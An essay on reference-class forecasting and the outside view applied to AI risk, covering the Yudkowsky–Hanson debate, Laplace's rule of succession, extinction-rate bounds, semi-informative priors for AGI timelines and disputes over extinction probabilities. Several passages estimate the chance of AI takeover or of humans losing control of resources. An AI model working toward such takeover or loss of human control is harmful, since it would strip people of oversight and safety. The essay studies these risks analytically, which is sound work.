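Yudkowsky answered that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He wrote that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like draws from an urn. People who compare AI with earlier events are using analogies, which they tend to choose after deciding what the answer ought to be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed".

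Hanson pointed out that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such condition. He then proposed a class for the case that Yudkowsky thought had none, consisting of situations in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it. Researchers could find out how often the predicted events happened and how long they took, and use regression to account for other characteristics of the predictions.

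Yudkowsky (2005) replied that Hanson had made up a class after he had formulated the question and had some idea of the answer. He asked why Hanson had not used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". He added that no list of the cases existed, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted and would tend to remember the examples that suited their thesis. He thought Kahneman's team was different because its class was obvious. He declined to say what makes a class obvious because he thought a list of criteria would only give people more points to argue about in their own favour.

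In his final message of the exchange, Hanson quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that ignoring what is special about a problem can feel irresponsible, so it requires deliberate effort. Hanson held that one can do statistics on any set of cases. He argued that inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement", just as simple linear models often predict better than experts.

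Requiring i.i.d. data is too strict. By that standard Kahneman had no outside view either, since Seymour recalled some teams from memory rather than drawing them at random. Yudkowsky still accepted Kahneman's textbook project as a valid case, which suggests that he really required an obvious class, a term he left undefined. Hanson's evidence has a similar gap, because researchers tested those linear models on many cases of the same kind. Their results do not show that a crude comparison helps when the cases are few and dissimilar.

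Hanson's proposed class is better than it sounds because it consists of predictions, which may be much alike in who makes them and why, even if the unprecedented events they describe have little in common. A proper count of how many came true would show how far to trust such a prediction before hearing the reasons for it. Nobody in the exchange made that count, though, and Yudkowsky's worry about memory seems justified, since a believer in AI who was asked for examples would probably think of the atomic bomb, and a sceptic would think of cold fusion.

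### Reference class tennis

The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2010, when a user called taw said people should dismiss the singularity because it belongs to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", whose success rate taw put at 0%. That rate depends on what counts as a new world. It may be right for religious prophecies of the end of the world, but someone in 1780 who expected machinery to transform society would have been correct. If the class includes only the prophecies, they rest on a different kind of reason than a forecast about computers does.

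Hanson preferred a class of past accelerations in growth, such as those that farming and industry brought, and he expected another. In his 2010 essay, Yudkowsky offered a rival class, partly to make fun of the exercise. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers after billions of years of blind evolution. He saw all three as great changes in how optimisation works, meaning the processes that produce well-designed things. This class would suggest that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

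Yudkowsky called arguing over which past cases to compare AI with "reference class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a new class and neither can win. If an AI improved itself abruptly, he argued, people could say afterwards that it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare it to agriculture, and if nothing happened, they would compare the excitement to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. He said he would rather reason about causes and accept that his predictions would be weak and vague.

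Such disagreements can arise in good faith. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) gives the example of a future war, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. There are plenty of data on wars in general, but they may hide a special danger. Wars between nuclear powers are more relevant, but there have been hardly any.

Yudkowsky also argues that ignoring the specifics of a case is justified only when there is evidence that thinking about them makes forecasts worse. For example, a student might have planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If the student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early, we can confidently predict about 1 day. We can also ignore the explanation of why this time will be different, because in many earlier cases thinking about the specifics only made students more optimistic.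 Someone who takes the outside view of AI may have data about economic growth, but has no comparable evidence that thinking about how a self-improving system would work makes forecasts worse. According to Yudkowsky, people had borrowed that conclusion from the homework studies.

Hanson answered in the comments that it was unfair to say he was trying to end the argument. He said he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case, and that his responses went well beyond a single projection from past growth. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end the argument, but said one of Hanson's posts had treated further argument as a desire to show off inside knowledge. Hanson replied that warning people about a type of argument that is often weak is not the same as trying to end a conversation.

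He also suggested a way to continue it. He wrote that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and should be judged by how well grounded their abstractions are. An outside view mostly uses surface features that are widely known to be useful, while an inside view uses more internal features and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how others had fared with the abstractions "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky wanted to remove the labels and list the underlying events. He thought agriculture would then seem to imply very little about self-improving AI.

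Hanson seems right about the charge itself. Yudkowsky is right that experiments on shopping justify ignoring the details of shopping plans and little else. But a commenter cited evidence closer to the topic, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that simple statistical models generally beat experts at forecasting political events. Yudkowsky said he was unsurprised that political experts did badly, given their incentives, and doubted that the models would look as good if researchers had built them only in retrospect. Tetlock's finding gives some support to Hanson's distrust of detailed stories about large events. Yudkowsky's alternative, reasoning from causes, also had no record of success on questions like this one.

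### The similarity rule

Yudkowsky's objections amount to a test, which we can call the similarity rule. A reference class fits only if the new case differs from its members no more than they differ from one another. In the 2010 essay he added that similar forces should be at work in each case. People who use a class that fails the test are reasoning by analogy, and they should not cite the shopping and homework studies as support.

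The student's next assignment passes easily because it differs from the last three about as much as they differ from one another, and the same student will do it.

Most new railways also satisfy the rule. Flyvbjerg's class covers projects in different countries and on different terrain, and an ordinary new line falls well within that variety. The first long-distance magnetic levitation line would probably not satisfy it. Its planners would still be foolish to ignore the record, because keen promoters, late design changes and unexpected ground could raise its cost too. The rule can exclude a useful class when the new case is unusual in a way that has little to do with the outcome.

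Grexit, the possible departure of Greece from the euro, is a harder case. When the Greek debt crisis came to a head in 2015, no country had left the euro, so the exit rate among euro members was zero. The economist Andrew Rose had counted almost seventy countries and territories that left a currency union after the Second World War and over sixty that stayed in one throughout, so a forecaster using his class would have started with a probability of exit of about one half. But many of those that left were former colonies giving up a colonial currency, whereas Greece belonged to a union of rich democracies whose treaties described no way to leave the currency. Greece differed from most of Rose's cases more than those cases differed from one another. The euro members were more similar to Greece, but there were few of them, they had shared the currency for only a few years, and most had never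 been in comparable trouble. Greece kept the euro, but that does not show that zero was the right estimate.

The rule does not quite exclude superintelligence from the class of past inventions, even though it seems clearly not to belong there, because past inventions also vary so much. A new case fits more easily into a more varied class, so a defender of precedent could make superintelligence fit just by adding odder inventions. The rule works only if we count only the differences that matter.

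A small example shows how much depends on this. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Speed of spread | Ability to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 | 0 |
| Vaccines | 5 | 0 |
| Software | 9 | 0 |
| Advanced AI | 6 | 4 |

Let the distance between two technologies be

$$d = |\text{difference in speed}| + w \times |\text{difference in planning}|,$$

where $w$ is the weight that we give to planning. For each technology, we take its average distance from the other three, and we exclude AI from the class if its average is the largest. With $w = 0.5$, AI's average is 4.7 and electricity's is 5.3, so AI belongs. With $w = 1$, AI's average is 6.7 and electricity's is 6.0, so it does not. Two people can apply the rule correctly to the same scores and disagree.

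For homework and railways, a forecaster can learn which differences count by checking which features went with late essays or large overruns, and will lose bets by weighting them badly. The weight of planning in the table can't be found this way, because the three past technologies all score 0 on it, so it has to come from an argument about causes. Leaving planning out needs such an argument too, because it amounts to setting $w$ to zero.

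The rule also applies equally to alarming and reassuring classes. Yudkowsky's pair, the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, would fail it badly, as he more or less admitted when he said that the dawn of self-improving AI would be neither of them. There is also no sharp line between a reference class and an analogy. Even someone who predicts this year's shopping from last year's has judged that nothing important has changed, though that judgement is very easy.

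### What people came to mean by the outside view

By 2021, people were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed the uses he had heard. Besides taking frequencies from similar cases, they included extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and deferring to experts or markets. Some people used it for the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. His list of uses for "inside view" was equally mixed, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists. He roughly estimated that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

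Kokotajlo complained that these other methods undeservedly shared the good reputation of reference class forecasting. For example, someone who lowers an estimate because people are biased towards drama has chosen both the bias and the size of the correction by intuition. The original lesson was to correct for bias by looking at what happened in similar cases. He also quoted a claim that, because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in the power of artificial general intelligence), people can only understand one through outside-view considerations. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He proposed permanently dropping the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method each time, whether it was a reference class, an analogy or a wild guess. He thought each of these methods had its uses.

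One reviewer of the post disagreed with its main point, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", yet those words still refer to something real. Many of the uses on the list seemed legitimate to the reviewer, and in the reviewer's experience the slogan "taboo the outside view" had generally made conversations worse. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask people what they meant. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice "very sensible" but stood by his own, and suggested that a poll might show whether the taboo had done good or harm.

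Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth argument an outside view overstated its strength, but still found the terms "outside" and "inside" useful. This reviewer used "outside" for arguments based on patterns and "inside" for arguments based on mechanisms, and considered neither kind better by definition. Much of the dispute about advanced AI does follow this distinction, but "pattern" and "mechanism" are better terms for it because they don't suggest that experiments have shown one kind of argument to be more accurate.

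### When a base rate goes out of date

A class can fit well for years and then stop fitting. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* argues that this is now happening to the classes people use to estimate what one person can achieve. The base rates showing that most researchers do incremental work and most start-ups fail come from people who worked without AI. The post compares them to travel times from the age of horses. A programmer designing a new language used to belong with other lone designers, few of whom found many users. With AI to write features and documentation, the same programmer resembles someone with a team of engineers. The post concludes that total failure is about as likely as before but the best outcomes have become far better, so people should be more ambitious.

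Unlike superintelligence, this change can already be measured. A mathematics researcher replied that AI tools sped up their work by a factor of 1.25 at best, and asked for examples of anyone who had gained a factor of five. This is only one person's guess from 2025, so it is weak evidence. A more lasting difficulty is that many of the base rates depend on competition. If every designer has the tireless engineers, the number of new languages may rise sharply while the number that programmers are willing to learn stays about the same. Faster work would make the old figures for how long a project takes obsolete, but the share of projects that become famous might stay about the same or even fall.

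The post argues for leaving one reference class, but it ends by recommending another. It cites writing, the Industrial Revolution and computers as earlier changes that forced people to give up inherited expectations, and suggests that we can learn from how they managed.

### Past alarms as a class

People who expect advanced AI to be manageable often rely on the record of past technological alarms. To get a base rate from that record, they would need to list the alarms and score how each turned out. Four familiar cases show the difficulty of doing this, though they are far too few and too deliberately chosen to give a frequency.

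| Alarm | What followed |
|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Companies sold it for decades and it harmed people's health around the world; the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Biologists paused some experiments and resumed them under safety rules; the cancer-causing bacteria that some had feared never spread |
| Gases that destroy ozone, 1974 | Governments agreed in 1987 to limit them, after serious damage to the ozone layer |
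| Y2K, 1990s | Programmers repaired most important systems, and there were few serious failures |

If we count the cases that humanity survived, all four qualify. If we count those where people acted before the harm was widespread, leaded petrol clearly fails and the ozone layer is debatable. If we count those where the alarm had no basis, only gene splicing plausibly qualifies, and even there the safety rules may deserve some of the credit. The Y2K fault was real, and programmers spent years repairing it partly because of the alarm, though it is often cited as a false alarm. An argument from precedent can therefore go wrong by counting successful precautions as proof that nobody needed them.

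Human survival is the outcome that matters most in the debate about AI, and the one we can learn least about from past cases. Humanity survived every case on any list people can compile, however dangerous the cases were, because extinction would have left nobody to compile the list.

Past alarms about technology are also a different class from past technologies. The people who introduced the ozone-destroying gases valued them for being safe, and decades passed before anyone raised an alarm. A list of feared technologies leaves out the harm technologies did before people feared them, so we can't use it to estimate how often technology in general proves manageable. We can use it to learn something about how reliable alarms are. If most of them were exaggerated, we should give less weight to the fact that many people are now alarmed about AI, but that would not show that AI is safe.

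A similar limit applies to the class of failed predictions about AI. *In Defense of the Outside View* puts Yudkowsky in that class, along with other researchers who made confident announcements about the future of AI. It grants that AI is physically possible but predicts that something else will happen, as happened with flying cars. A run of missed dates is a good reason to distrust the next date, but a much weaker reason to think that the predicted AI will never arrive. It has hardly any bearing on whether people could manage that AI if it did arrive.

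## Probabilities for events that have never happened

People sometimes conclude that the base rate of human extinction from technology is zero because no invention has ever killed everyone. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) describes and rejects a version of this argument that counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture.

An event that has never been observed can still happen. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. The roughly 13,000 babies tested before her had all correctly tested negative, so the observed rate of false positives was zero. If the true rate had also been zero, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. But only about one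 baby in 250,000 has it, so even a very low rate of false positives would make a mistake more likely than the disorder. Winkler and colleagues estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder.

### What a clean record supports

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones. Suppose that every trial carries the same unknown chance $p$ of disaster, and that before seeing any trials we consider every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this starting judgement a prior. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a disaster is $(1-p)^n$, so after a clean record we weight each value of $p$ by that amount. The chance of disaster in the next trial is then the weighted average of $p$:

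$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is the rule of succession for a record with no disasters in it.

We can also ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record became surprising. If we call a record surprising when it would occur only 5% of the time, the upper bound on $p$ satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$, and since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than thirty patients. For shorter records it is better to solve the equation exactly, which gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

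| Relevant past cases | Estimate for the next case | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 2 | 25% | 78% |

All three rows could describe the same history. To reach a hundred cases, we have to treat inventions like the plough and the telephone as relevant. These could not have killed everyone however people had used them, so their harmlessness is hardly evidence about a technology that might. If we count only inventions that informed people seriously feared could end civilisation, ten is probably generous. If we count only those that might let a few people kill most of the others, we may be left with nuclear weapons and engineered germs. If we count only systems that plan better than people do, there are no past cases, and Laplace's rule gives 50%, which comes entirely from the prior. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which cases we choose to count.

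The prior matters too, and Laplace's is a strange choice here. It gives half of its weight to risks above 50%, so anyone who held it before the first invention would have put the chance of that invention killing everyone at one half. After $n$ harmless technologies, it puts the chance of surviving $m$ more at $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 100 harmless technologies, the risk from the next one is therefore about 1%, but the chance of surviving the next 100 is only 101/201, or roughly even.

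Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different answers. One common alternative puts more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and near 1 and gives $0.5/(n+1)$, or about half of Laplace's figure for long records. Winkler and colleagues argue that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, and that we should start from what we know. In one of their examples, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for medical scans, so the $3/n$ bound is 1.8%. But only about 15 in 10,000 patients had reacted to the old agent, and a doctor who expected the new one to be about as safe would get an estimate of 0.02% and an upper bound of 0.11%.

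This advice is difficult to follow for superintelligence because there is no older version with a known accident rate. People have to base their prior on their general views about AI, which are what they disagree about.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Humanity has a much longer clean record against natural dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all of these together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant $\mu$, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is

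$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}.$$

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, our chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a higher rate almost impossible. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given us a one in ten chance, and they think the true rate is likely lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago lowers this likely upper limit to 1 in 870,000.

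The calculation assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. That is reasonable for asteroids, which are no more common than they used to be. But our ancestors did not live with nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from their survival how dangerous those weapons are. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate by President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. They include artificial general intelligence among the technologies whose risks we should be slow to dismiss.

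The natural bound is still useful for dangers that people have made worse but did not create. For example, modern travel could spread a natural disease more widely than in the past. If such a disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest bound. We can't make this comparison for superintelligence because it has no natural version.

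### Only survivors can count

Only survivors can calculate such a bound or compile a list of past alarms. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

Suppose a thousand planets each make ten dangerous inventions. On half of them each invention has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and on the other half the chance is 50%. About 452 of the 500 safer planets will survive all ten inventions, but probably at most one of the others will. Every surviving planet has the same record of ten inventions and no extinctions. But nearly all of them are safer planets, so a historian who knew these numbers could be fairly confident of living on one.

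Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far selection could distort their bound. They supposed that people had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. In their main model, if extinction rates were high and this step were slow, survivors would see a short history. For example, if an extinction were expected every thousand years and the step were expected to take a million, the few lineages that reached it would typically have done so within about a thousand years. Our history is two hundred times as long. Allowing for selection in this model changes the bounds by less than a factor of two.

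The distortion is severe only if the step takes a fixed time, or nearly so. If nobody could study the past until 195,000 years had gone by, surviving those years provides no information, because anyone able to ask the question must have survived them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible and point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than a hundred thousand years before they became widespread elsewhere. They also checked their bounds against the extinction rates of other mammals, which did not have to survive for us to study them.

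Even the fixed-time model discounts only the years before observers existed. There were scientists and historians long before 1945, so on that model our survival since then counts in full as evidence about nuclear weapons. This makes observation selection a weaker objection to the argument from precedent than it first seems. The larger problem is that we have only eighty years of experience with a few dangerous technologies, none of which resembled superintelligence in the respects that worry people.

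### Borrowing a prior from other cases

If there are no direct cases, we can try to take a prior from indirect ones. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate when people will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a program that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost. His method treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains. A trial is a "success" if AGI arrives that year, whether or not its arrival is a disaster.

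Davidson first showed why Laplace's rule fails. The field of AI dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. At that point there were no past trials, so the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year and more than 90% within a decade. If we call each day a trial, it gives 50% for the first day. Davidson replaced the one half with a first-trial probability $f$, which he chose together with the length of a trial. In the simplest version, the chance of success after $n$ failures becomes

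$$\frac{1}{1/f + n}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case in which $f = 1/2$. Davidson favoured values between 1/100 and 1/1,000, after looking at how long other ambitious technologies had taken. Given 64 failed years up to the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 9% with $f = 1/100$ and 1.5% with $f = 1/1{,}000$, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Davidson also considered versions in which trials accumulate faster as investment in research grows. His central estimate was about 8%, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

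A higher first-trial probability can lead to a lower forecast. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who initially gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2. By 2020, after many failures, this person thinks there is a 92% chance that AGI is impossible and a 1.6% chance that it arrives by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the failures are much less surprising, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

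A commenter on the LessWrong version of the guide, *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, called the approach useless because there was no clear first trial at building AGI, let alone a sensible probability that it would succeed. That seems too harsh, since Davidson's range shows the uncertainty and his criticism of Laplace's rule holds either way. But he deliberately left out everything AI researchers had achieved. His method would give the same forecast whether or not computers could yet hold a conversation, so it is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI.

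In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected priors for an AI catastrophe. He took several classes of event that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to and asked how often catastrophe had followed in each. Depending on how these priors are combined, the estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
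|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0 | 0.06% |
| Current AI systems | 0 | 0.1% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0 | 67% |

The row for inventions uses the prior that gives $0.5/(n+1)$. The two ends of its range imply about 81 past cases and about 7. These counts probably differ because Freitas-Groff counted both single inventions and whole categories of them, which again shows how much the estimate depends on the count.

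The row for species has the widest range. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only species in the class, the extinction rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also divided by the eight species of great ape, since the other seven had caused no extinctions that he knew of, which gave 6.25%. Dividing by 450 species of primate gave 0.11%. The same extinctions therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of up to 450, depending on how intelligent an animal must be to count as a case. The 67% comes from counting genera of large animals instead of species.

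Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, says it needed many subjective decisions, and advises readers to adjust his numbers by intuition. He gave most weight to the species class. He argues that the exercise is still useful because it shows which classes someone needs to reach a high or a low number. Most of his classes give little support to a probability of doom above one half, and anyone who considers the danger negligible has to rely mainly on asteroids and similar threats. He also estimated how much of humanity's resources AI might come to control, and got averages of roughly 16% to 26%. On these priors, people are much more likely to lose control of a large share of their resources than to die out.

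### The case against the numbers

In the same period, people began citing such probabilities to governments as grounds for regulation. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard these probabilities. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a reason they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

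One way to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened is to use frequencies from past cases, but the estimate depends on which cases are counted as similar, which is known as the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past cases is always a matter of degree, but they argue that extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

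Another method is to calculate the probability from a theory. Asteroids are one of the few existential risks for which this works. Records of thousands of small impacts show how much less frequent impacts become as their energy rises, and astronomers can extend this relation to impacts larger than any that people have witnessed. Data from nuclear tests help establish how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture around the world. The theory therefore covers a fatal asteroid even though the data don't include one, as with the pendulum released from 170 degrees. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and how people will govern it.

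That leaves subjective judgement, which differs greatly from person to person. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

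| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' high estimate is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the forecasters' written reasons were speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of the danger, and that few forecasters changed their minds.

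The hundredfold gap is between the top of one group and the bottom of the other, and the medians differ only by a factor of eight. Even the superforecasters' median is about forty times the strictest upper bound on natural risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, over the same period. Most participants therefore agreed that AI was more dangerous than nature, though they may have shared a mistake.

### Could a track record settle it?

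When a forecaster has usually been right, we sometimes trust their number even if nobody can explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a track record would not reveal exaggerated estimates of rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%.

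F is the better forecaster, but only slightly. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under this rule, F's average advantage is about 0.000025 per forecast, while luck moves a single score by about 0.3. Averaging over $N$ forecasts reduces the effect of luck to about $0.3/\sqrt{N}$. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, F would need about a trillion. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

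That conclusion is too strong, because the numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, they would get identical scores on the 99% of events where they agree, so luck on those events wouldn't affect the comparison. A similar calculation then gives about 100,000 forecasts under either rule, of which only the 1,000 or so that G puts at 1% matter. G expects ten of those events to happen, and about five will. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is even easier to catch, because by the $3/n$ rule 300 such forecasts without a single event would already look suspicious.

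So researchers could find out whether someone tends to exaggerate rare risks, but it would be harder to find out whether that person exaggerates the risk of AI-caused extinction. They would need hundreds of events similar enough to it that skill at forecasting them would carry over, and choosing those events raises the reference class problem again. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, using the example of a successful election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year.

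Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that existing estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which may lead cautious forecasters to raise their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there are also reasons for bias in the other direction, but they set these aside because, they argue, the people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof.

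### In defence of putting a number on it

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, who used to work for the institute that ran the tournament, replied that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. People differ widely in what they mean by "very unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor write of policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and readers may disagree about how small a risk that is.

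In the reply's example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then AI helps someone launch a cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic moves to one in a thousand, while the worried person moves only to 10.2%. The sceptic's estimate rises by a much larger factor because the attack was far more surprising to the sceptic, who had given it a 1% chance, than to the worried person, who had given it 80%.

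The sceptic's numbers in this example are inconsistent. Someone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and who would accept a risk of one in a thousand if it happened, already accepts an overall risk of at least $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original figure. The error supports the case for using numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that few people handle very small probabilities well.

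The reply also defends estimates that change. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. These estimates were useful because newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides at the time. But there had been many invasions before, and troop movements gave the forecasters new evidence every week. It is less clear what forecasters should watch for with AI, though the reply suggests that much of the value of forecasting comes from agreeing on such warning signs.

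A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asked how they could know this. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to help if the risk is high as well.

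This objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that a probability of 3% or 10% cannot by itself justify a costly policy to people who doubt the number. Their argument against restrictions needs separate support, because it depends on comparing risks that they say nobody can measure. Placing the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is a reasonable political principle, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

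Another reader pointed out that it isn't clear what the probability refers to. Asteroids would keep coming if people did nothing, so we can estimate the risk without countermeasures and then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. AI exists only because people build it, and firms try to make their systems controllable partly to help sell them, so there is no obvious baseline in which people develop AI but do nothing about safety. Two forecasters who give probabilities of 1% and 10% may therefore agree about the technology but disagree about how much effort people will put into making it safe.

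### What follows from not knowing

If we have no evidence at all, we might apply the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart. It works well for dice, which have an obvious list of six outcomes, but for AI the answer depends on how we divide up the future. If the two outcomes are "AI kills everyone" and "it does not", each gets 50%. If we split the second into "AI disappoints", "AI is useful and people stay in charge" and "AI takes charge but people survive", extinction gets 25%. If we instead split the first by cause of death, extinction gets more than 50%. Laplace's rule gave 50% for the first day or the first year of AI research for much the same reason.

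Alexander defends a limited form of the principle. If someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", and we know nothing about either word, he thinks we should say 50%, and that any other number requires a specific argument. This is reasonable for a single meaningless question, but it can't be a general rule, because if we gave 50% to each of three outcomes that exclude one another, the total would be 150%. Alexander does not rely on the principle for AI. He estimated the risk of extinction at 33%, which he said came from thinking about the question for a long time.

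Alexander accused the economist Tyler Cowen of making the opposite inference, that we need not worry about the danger because we know nothing about it. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. His main counterexample is an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want to do, such as trade with us, convert us, study us or kill everyone, and give each a probability of 1%. But the items may not be equally likely, and we could make the estimated danger as small as we liked by adding more harmless ones.

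In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observed that nobody at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of what they would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario for advanced AI is fairly unlikely. He also gave a reason to distrust the feeling that disaster is probable: destruction is easy to imagine, while a future in which everything holds together is complicated and hard to describe, so people who keep arguing about the subject will tend to become more pessimistic whatever the truth is.

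Cowen thought the danger deserved attention. He supported work on making AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it. He favoured going ahead because he thought stopping would not be safe either. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technical change was ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" was not an option, and international agreement to hold AI back was out of reach. Someone who asks whether we would board a plane that might not land is assuming that we could stay on the ground. Alexander's starship example also leaves out the choice between two dangers.

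Alexander is still right about the inference. "AI kills everyone" is not a specific scenario in Cowen's sense, because it could happen in many ways. If there were forty separate routes to extinction, each with a probability of half a percent and no two of which could occur together, the total would be 20%. Agnosticism about the details therefore gives no reason to think that extinction is improbable. Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He expected the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, even though he said nobody is good at making long-term predictions about radical technologies. A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the...* noted that real uncertainty about safety should temper optimism as well as pessimism.

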